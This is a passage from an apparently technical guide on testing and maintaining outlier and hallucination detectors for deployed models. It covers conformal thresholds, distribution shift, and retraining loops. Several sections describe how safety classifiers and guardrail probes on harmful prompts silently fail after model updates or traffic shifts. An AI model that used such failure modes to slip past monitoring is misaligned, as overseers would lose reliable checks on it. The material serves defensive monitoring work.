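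Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, found the same weakness in a larger test of 22 detection methods on 12 open models and six datasets. A simple baseline that compares texts, without access to the model's internals, detected hallucinations almost perfectly on widely used benchmarks, because how those benchmarks were built gave the labels away. When the study controlled for these clues, most established methods performed close to chance. The consistent exceptions were SAPLMA and a new method called DRIFT, both of which train on labelled answers. This is a serious problem for methods that claim not to need labels, although one of them might still work on a particular model and topic.

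Judged by Chen and colleagues' list, the tests of HaloScope do well on natural mistakes, because the answers came from the monitored models, but badly on checked labels, because BLEURT supplied the labels. The list leaves out a test set from a different source than the training data and a realistic share of false answers, both of which matter for a detector trained on a log. TRIVIA+ lacks a realistic share of false answers because of how Chen and colleagues picked its questions.

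### A checklist for a fair test

1. Hold out whole kinds of outlier. Sort the outliers that reviewers have confirmed by subject, remove one subject from the training log, and test on it. Repeat this for each subject and report the worst result next to the average.
2. Test on traffic from after the training log ends, and on any new file format, document length or model version that users are about to get.
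3. Collect a hundred or more requests that fall just outside what the service covers. The people who answer customer complaints will know plenty.
4. Include familiar requests in an unfamiliar form, such as another language or a bad photograph, and count how many the detector rejects.
5. Run at least one detector that never used the log, such as KNN+ for images or perplexity for text, on the same test set. For hallucinations, add answer length. If the trained detector can't beat these on held-out kinds of outlier, the log is only teaching it to recognise old problems.
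6. Fix the layer, the threshold and all other settings before looking at the test outliers.
7. Have two people grade each test answer and a third decide when they disagree. If that costs too much, compare the automatic grader with people on 100 answers first, and don't let the same language model act as both detector and grader.
8. Put refusals in a category of their own.
9. Report the share of flags that would be correct at the expected π, together with FPR95 or AUROC.
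10. Give the number of outliers behind each figure. If a detector accepts 5 of 50 outliers of some kind, the rate is 10% with a standard error of about 4 points, which is too uncertain to choose between two good detectors.

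## Setting the threshold and keeping the detector up to date

The choice of threshold depends on how often outliers arrive and what the service does with flagged requests. If a service gets a million requests a day, 1% of them OOD, and its threshold accepts 95% of ordinary requests, it will flag 49,500 ordinary requests a day whichever detector it uses. A detector with an FPR95 of 1.88%, SAL's average in seen-outlier tests, also catches 9,812 of the 10,000 outliers, so about 17% of flagged requests are outliers. A detector with an FPR95 of 41.29%, which Abbas and colleagues reported for Medix on outliers from a new source, catches 5,871, so about 11% of flagged requests are outliers.

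Accepting 95% of ordinary requests is a convention for comparing papers, and a service can choose a stricter threshold. The table assumes that scores follow bell curves of equal width.

| Ordinary requests flagged per day | Outliers caught (FPR95 1.88%) | Flags that are right | Outliers caught (FPR95 41.29%) | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49,500 (5%) | 9,812 | 17% | 5,871 | 11% |
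| 9,900 (1%) | 9,190 | 48% | 3,220 | 25% |
| 990 (0.1%) | 7,370 | 88% | 1,100 | 53% |

### Refusing, reviewing or logging

If the service refuses flagged requests, every false alarm turns away someone with a legitimate question. With the better detector, moving from the 1% threshold to 5% means refusing 39,600 more ordinary requests to stop about 620 more outliers. That is worthwhile only if accepting an outlier does at least 64 times as much harm as refusing an ordinary request. Moving from 0.1% to 1% means refusing only about five more ordinary requests for each extra outlier stopped, so 1% is a sensible starting point for many services.

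If people review the flagged requests, a false alarm delays the request and takes some of a reviewer's time. At a minute per request, the 5% threshold creates 989 hours of work a day and the 1% threshold creates 318 hours, enough for about 40 full-time reviewers. A team of ten could read 4,800 requests a day, so it should review the 4,800 with the highest scores and let the number of reviewers set the threshold.

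Logging a false alarm takes almost no effort, so a loose threshold is fine. Reading 600 requests flagged at the 5% threshold would turn up about 100 outliers for the next round of training, compared with about six in 600 random requests.

### What a conformal threshold guarantees

A developer can set the false-alarm rate, the share of ordinary requests the detector flags, using a reference set that neither the classifier nor the detector trained on. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, show how to do this with a guarantee. If higher scores $s$ mean more unusual inputs, a new request $x$ gets the p-value

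$$p(x)=\frac{1+\#\{i: s(x_i)\ge s(x)\}}{n+1},$$

where $x_1,\dots,x_n$ are the reference examples. If 7 of 999 examples score at least as high as the new request, its p-value is 0.008, and a service with a target of 1% flags it. An ordinary request has an equal chance of landing in any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, and only ten of them lead to a flag. The false-alarm rate is therefore at most 1%, however bad the detector is.

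The argument requires exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the reference examples and the new ordinary request is equally likely. Independent draws from one unchanging distribution meet this condition.

The guarantee holds on average over possible reference sets, but a developer has only one. With 999 examples, the actual false-alarm rate of a 1% threshold lies between about 0.5% and 1.7% for 95% of reference sets, or roughly 5,000 to 17,000 ordinary requests a day in the example. With 9,999 examples, the range is 0.8% to 1.2%. As the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) points out, an unlucky set shifts every p-value in the same direction, so the error doesn't average out over a day's traffic. Bates and colleagues also give stricter p-values, whose guarantee holds for the developer's own set with a chosen probability, but using them can mean missing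 more outliers.

Setting the threshold this way doesn't limit how many outliers get through. In *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback*, Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak (2024) report that the usual 95% threshold let through 60% to 96% of outliers on the image benchmark OpenOOD.

The share of wrong flags is easier to control. Bates and colleagues prove that the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, a standard method for running many tests at once, keeps the expected share below a target $q$ when applied to these p-values. It sorts the $m$ p-values of a batch, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest is at most $kq/m$, and flags the $k$ requests with the smallest p-values. In the example, with a target of 10%, the better detector would flag about 8,000 requests a day and catch 71% of outliers. The weaker one would catch fewer than 1%, so no threshold makes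 it both useful and precise. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) derives upper bounds on the share of wrong flags that hold at all thresholds at once, so a developer can compare thresholds before choosing one.

Outliers hidden in the reference set usually make the threshold too strict. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, tested this with CIFAR-10 as the ordinary data. With 5% outliers in the reference set and a target false-alarm rate of 1%, the actual rate was only 0.4%, and the detector caught about half as many outliers as with a clean set. Deleting the highest-scoring 5% of the reference set also removed some ordinary examples, which raised the false-alarm rate to 3.6%. When people checked just the 50 highest-scoring examples and removed only the real outliers, the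 rate was 0.8%, and the detector regained most of the detections it had lost.

### How shift breaks the guarantee

Suppose 80% of the reference set is in English and 20% in Spanish, and the detector flags 0.5% of ordinary English requests and 3% of ordinary Spanish ones. The overall false-alarm rate is 1%. If Spanish later grows to half of the traffic, the rate rises to 1.75%, although the requests in each language haven't changed.

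The same thing happens with hallucination detectors. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (Wang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) uses a reference set of known false answers to trivia and school maths questions to set a threshold meant to catch a chosen share of LLaMA-3-8B's false answers. When the researchers varied the mix of the two subjects, the share caught varied widely. It stayed closer to the target when they computed a separate threshold for each question from the most similar reference examples. Their proofs cover versions that use the subject of each reference example, but not this one. Trivia and maths are also unusually easy to tell apart.

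Another correction, weighted conformal prediction, gives more weight to reference examples that resemble the new traffic. It estimates the weights with a classifier that distinguishes old traffic from new. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, found that this failed without warning for three of four safety classifiers. Their embeddings have so many dimensions that the weighting classifier separated old and new traffic perfectly, so every reference example got the same minimum weight and the correction had no effect. Reducing the embeddings to 32 dimensions helped on the one kind of shift where Leong measured it.

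Newer hallucination detectors use similar tests. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (Li, Magesh and Veeravalli, 2025) treats detection as a hypothesis test modelled on OOD detection. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) compares the uncertainty over an answer's tokens with a reference distribution from correct answers. A reference distribution built from short answers could fail on long ones for the same reason that the English one fails on Spanish.

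For most developers, a fresh reference set is simpler than a correction. They could take 5,000 recent requests from the unfiltered log, check the 50 with the highest scores and remove the real outliers. This also satisfies the condition in Bashari and colleagues' theorem, which limits the number of checked examples to the target rate times one more than the size of the set.

### Signs that a detector is going stale

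The easiest sign to check is the share of traffic that the detector flags, compared with the same weekday in earlier weeks. Leong's monitor compares the last 100 or 200 scores with a fixed set of earlier ones and raises an alarm when the two distributions differ too much. It detected 86.8% of artificial shifts, and with a window of 100 it took about 40 inputs on average. These shifts were large, because most of the new inputs were harmful prompts and the earlier ones were benign. On mixed traffic resembling a real service, false alarms were 5.4 times as common until Leong recalibrated the monitor on such traffic.

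A steady flag rate is weak evidence that nothing has changed. In the example with the 1% threshold, the better detector flags 1.9% of traffic. If the share of outliers halves while the false-alarm rate rises to about 1.5%, the flag rate stays the same. *Conformal Blindness* (2026) proves a more general result: even with the best possible score, a drastic change in the data can leave conformal p-values looking exactly as they did before, so an alarm based on them doesn't go off.

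Rescoring a fixed reference set every week detects changes to parts of the system, such as the model, the prompt template or the image compression. Because the inputs are always the same, any shift in their scores must come from the system. This check can't detect a change in what users send.

A small weekly labelled sample covers both. In the case where the flag rate stayed at 1.9%, a reviewer who read 200 flagged requests would easily notice the share of correct flags falling from 48% to 24%. Missed outliers are harder to find. Among 1,000 random unflagged requests, a reviewer would expect to find about one outlier with the better detector and seven with the weaker one. Over a few weeks, the reviewer could notice a collapse from these samples but not a gradual decline, so they should also read some requests that scored just below the threshold.

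### After a model update

A model update changes the embeddings, and a detector trained on the old ones can fail even if its AUROC doesn't change. If an update raises every score by one standard deviation, AUROC stays the same, but a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary requests now flags about 9%.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured this on 16 public model updates. They trained linear detectors of harmful prompts on the old model's embeddings, set a 1% false-alarm rate and applied them unchanged to the new model. Some updates were tested on two datasets, and the false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten of the 18 tests. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%, when the instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B replaced the base version, although AUROC fell by only 0.6 points. In the example service, a 15.12% rate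 would mean about 150,000 false alarms a day. One update had the opposite effect, and the share of harmful prompts caught dropped from 74% to 37%.

The threshold is easy to repair without new labels. Recomputing it from the new model's scores on stored benign prompts brought the false-alarm rate back to its target in all nine tests of this method.

Other updates damage the ranking too. Duan (2026) found in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* that AUROC fell by at least 5 points in 43% to 54% of cases after fine-tuning, but in only 1.9% after quantisation, which stores the weights with fewer bits. In a follow-up test, learning a map between the two models' embeddings from unlabelled inputs repaired all 111 damaged cases. However, Duan counted a repair as successful if it recovered half of the lost AUROC or brought it above 70%. Shire and Kim tried two such maps, and with one the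 false-alarm rate at the old threshold was still off by a factor of more than 1.5 in every test. The threshold therefore also needs recomputing after a repair.

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, report a more dramatic failure, in which a toxicity classifier's AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.50 while its average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73. This shows that average confidence is a poor way to detect such failures, though the test was extreme. They simulated the update by adding noise, which they describe as tilting each embedding by about 1 degree. By their formula for random noise, however, noise of 0.02 in each of 896 dimensions tilts an embedding by about 30 degrees.

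Refitting the detector is the safest response to a change of model, and it takes little labour if the developer has kept the logged text. For a hallucination detector, the new model has to generate its own answers to the logged questions, because the old answers contain the old model's mistakes.

### Retraining without repeating mistakes

New deployment data can help the detector recognise new kinds of outlier, but a detector trained on its own labels also repeats its mistakes. Suppose a developer builds a new reference set every month from requests that the detector accepted, and sets the threshold to flag 1% of it. The first month's false alarms are missing from the second month's reference set, so the next threshold is stricter. If the traffic and the scores don't change, the detector rejects 11% of ordinary requests after 12 rounds. If the threshold is set to flag 5% each month, it rejects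 46%. The detector would reject the same unusual requests every time, perhaps those from people who write in dialect.

Missed outliers cause the opposite error. If a new kind of outlier makes up 1% of traffic and the detector accepts all of these outliers, the next reference set includes them as ordinary data, and training then teaches the detector to accept them. Both problems arise when a developer replaces the original labelled data with accepted traffic that nobody has checked. SAL avoids them as long as its filter starts from the original data.

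Human labels can break the loop. In *ASAT* (Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak, 2025), a person labels every flagged input and a random 20% of the accepted ones. Each missed outlier in that sample counts five times, to account for those in the unlabelled 80%. The method retrains the score periodically, but it uses the new version only if it accepts clearly more of a fixed set of ordinary examples than the old one when both thresholds are set to keep missed outliers below 5%.

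In tests with CIFAR-10 as the ordinary data and an unchanging mix of outliers, ASAT kept the miss rate below 5% and eventually accepted more ordinary inputs than a method that adjusted only the threshold. When the outliers changed to a kind harder to tell from ordinary images, the miss rate rose above 5% for a while. In one such test it rose further than with threshold adjustment alone, because the retrained score had specialised in the old outliers. The proof covers only unchanging outliers and a more cautious version of the algorithm than the one in the experiments.

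Labelling 20% of accepted traffic is also unrealistic for a large service, since in the example that is nearly 200,000 requests a day. Labelling 0.1% would mean about 980 requests a day, but with the better detector this would find less than one missed outlier a day. Each one would have to be weighted by 1,000, so the estimate would take weeks to settle.

A fixed labelled test set takes much less work. It should include every kind of outlier that reviewers have confirmed, and none of its examples should be used for training. The developer releases a retrained detector only if it does at least as well as the old one on each kind, since an average could hide a kind that the new detector no longer detects.

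Another sensible safeguard is to limit how much the detector can change in each round, although neither ASAT nor the work of Bashari and colleagues tests such a limit. One way is to run the old and new detectors on the same 100,000 logged requests and count the disagreements. If there are more than, say, 500, a person reads a sample of them before the release. Exceeding the limit should trigger a review rather than an automatic rejection, because a strict limit would slow the response to a real change.

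Old outliers should stay in the training data for the same reason that they belong in the test set. Yamada and colleagues found that using only recent outliers speeds up adaptation after a change, but leaves fewer examples for estimating the miss rate, so the threshold has to be more cautious. A developer can instead train on both old and recent outliers and estimate the current miss rate from recent labels alone.
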